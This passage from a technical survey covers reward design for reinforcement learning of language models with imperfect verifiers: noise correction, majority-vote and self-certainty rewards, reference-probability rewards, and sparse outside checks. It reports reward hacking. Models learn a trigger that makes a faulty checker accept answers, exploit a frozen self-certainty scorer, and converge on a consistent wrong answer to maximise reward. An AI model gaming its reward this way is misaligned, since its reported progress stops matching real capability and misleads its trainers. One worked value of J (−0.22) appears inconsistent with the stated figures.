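If ρ+ and ρ− are known, a trainer can instead correct the rewards by subtracting ρ+ and dividing by J. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0. But dividing by a small J magnifies the noise. The trainer also has to apply the correction after normalising the group, because normalisation would otherwise cancel it.

Another version of the correction needs only ρ−, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about 10% of the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from such corrections with real verifiers. The corrections assume that errors are random. They failed when the reference answers were wrong in the same ways as the model's own answers, and nobody has tested them against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

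Those errors seem to require a better verifier on at least some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten let most stalled runs progress slowly, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty checker accepted everything and only the perfect one affected learning.

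### Confidence and majority votes as rewards

Some methods remove the verifier and reward a model for its own confidence. RLCR and SVR, described in earlier sections, instead use an answer key to reward accurate confidence.

One method uses self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty measures how far the model's token predictions are from uniform, and the most self-certain traces in each group get a positive advantage. A second method gives a reward of 1 to every trace that reaches the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest. For the five traces ending in 17, 17, 17, 9 and 15, where 17 is correct, the second method gives the same rewards as a perfect checker. If three traces ended in 15 and only one in 17, it would train the model to give the wrong answer.

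These rewards can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, so its average accuracy is 52%. Rewarding the majority answer makes the model give its more common answer to each question even more often. If it ends up always giving that answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it can no longer solve the 40 questions it used to get right 40% of the time.

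Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a similar result. Across three models, training on majority votes maintained or improved average accuracy, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

The early gains can still be large. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 test questions, with majority votes in place of an answer key, raised its score on them from 12.9% to 40.2%.

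However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an unreliable model for testing any reward. Training it with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen some test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

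A high share of correct rewards can be misleading too. At the start of one run, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 17, and of ten traces, two end in 15, one ends in 17, and seven each end in a different wrong answer. The majority answer is 15. The seven other wrong traces correctly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But only the two traces that end in 15 have a positive advantage. On this question, ρ− is 1 and ρ+ is 2/9, so J is −0.22.

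#### Why the gains do not last

A model can earn the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving the same answer on every attempt, even if that answer is wrong. The reward can therefore keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the reward rose. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

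One study compared several rewards based only on the model's own outputs, using full-sized training sets. All the rewards eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

Results for self-certainty seem to depend on the length of training. When a fixed copy of the original model calculated the scores, the model being trained learned to exploit it by about step 100. Training on the current model's own scores remained stable for all 150 steps of that experiment, but longer runs in other studies collapsed. Various methods can delay the collapse, but without outside information they cannot correct errors the model makes consistently.

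### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

VeriFree and RLPR also use the model's probabilities, but they measure its confidence in a reference answer. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on how likely it is to write the reference answer next. Becoming more confident in a wrong answer therefore lowers the reward.

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the model assigns to the whole reference answer. Suppose that, after some reasoning trace for √(y − 1) = 4, the model would write 17 with probability 0.8. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 80% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.8 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the model samples. The averages match only if there is a single correct way to write the answer.

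RLPR instead averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, VeriFree's reward is their product, 0.08, while RLPR's is 0.63. One unlikely token therefore lowers RLPR's reward much less. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's reward matched human judgements of correctness on general questions with an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one.

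Both methods avoid a judge's false positives, but they can still undervalue right answers that differ from the reference. A model that would write "3 hours" may give a reference answer of "180 minutes" a low probability. Adding equivalent answers to VeriFree's references helped only slightly. Both methods also need a reference answer for every problem, and a wrong reference would train the model to give a wrong answer.

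### Adding a small amount of outside checking

Occasional outside checks can prevent much of the damage from majority-vote rewards. JURY-RL, a 2026 method that Gupta and Joshi cover, takes the most common answer in each group, translates it into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. Only one answer per group needs a proof, so this takes much less computation than checking every trace. Across nine benchmarks, three models trained with JURY-RL did about as well as they did when trained with an answer key. In one comparison, the average scores were 35.40 and 35.56.

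This pipeline, discussed earlier with proof checkers, had a precision of 84.5%. Its errors did not noticeably harm training in these experiments, perhaps because a model can't easily learn to cause faulty translations.

Another approach is to get correct labels for some of the problems. In one study, labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but labels for a random 20% did not.

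A rough calculation shows why it matters which questions are labelled. In a separate study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions. Labelling a random 20% of questions would correct about a fifth of these errors, leaving about 21% wrong. Labelling the same number of questions, but only ones with a wrong majority answer, would leave about 6% wrong, though no method can identify those questions perfectly.

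A weak verifier can also help if it only adjusts the votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a verifier that used outside tools gave extra weight to the traces it accepted. Its precision was only 25% to 39%, so most of the traces it accepted were wrong. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that the weighted votes outperformed ordinary majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every trace the verifier rejected made results worse.

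A verifier with low precision can still be useful when correct answers are rare. For example, if 10% of all traces are correct and 30% of accepted traces are correct, acceptance multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by almost four.

In the next example, such a verifier helps when used to weight votes but fails when used to filter traces. It accepts six of 14 traces, and two of those six are right. In the weighted vote, each accepted trace counts as 2.5 votes and each rejected trace as 1.

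| Answer | Traces | Accepted | Majority vote | Accepted traces only | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| First wrong answer | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Second wrong answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |

Majority voting would train the model on the first wrong answer, and the filter would train it on the second. The weighted vote picks the right answer, but only if an accepted trace counts as more than two votes and fewer than three. The best weight depends on the verifier.
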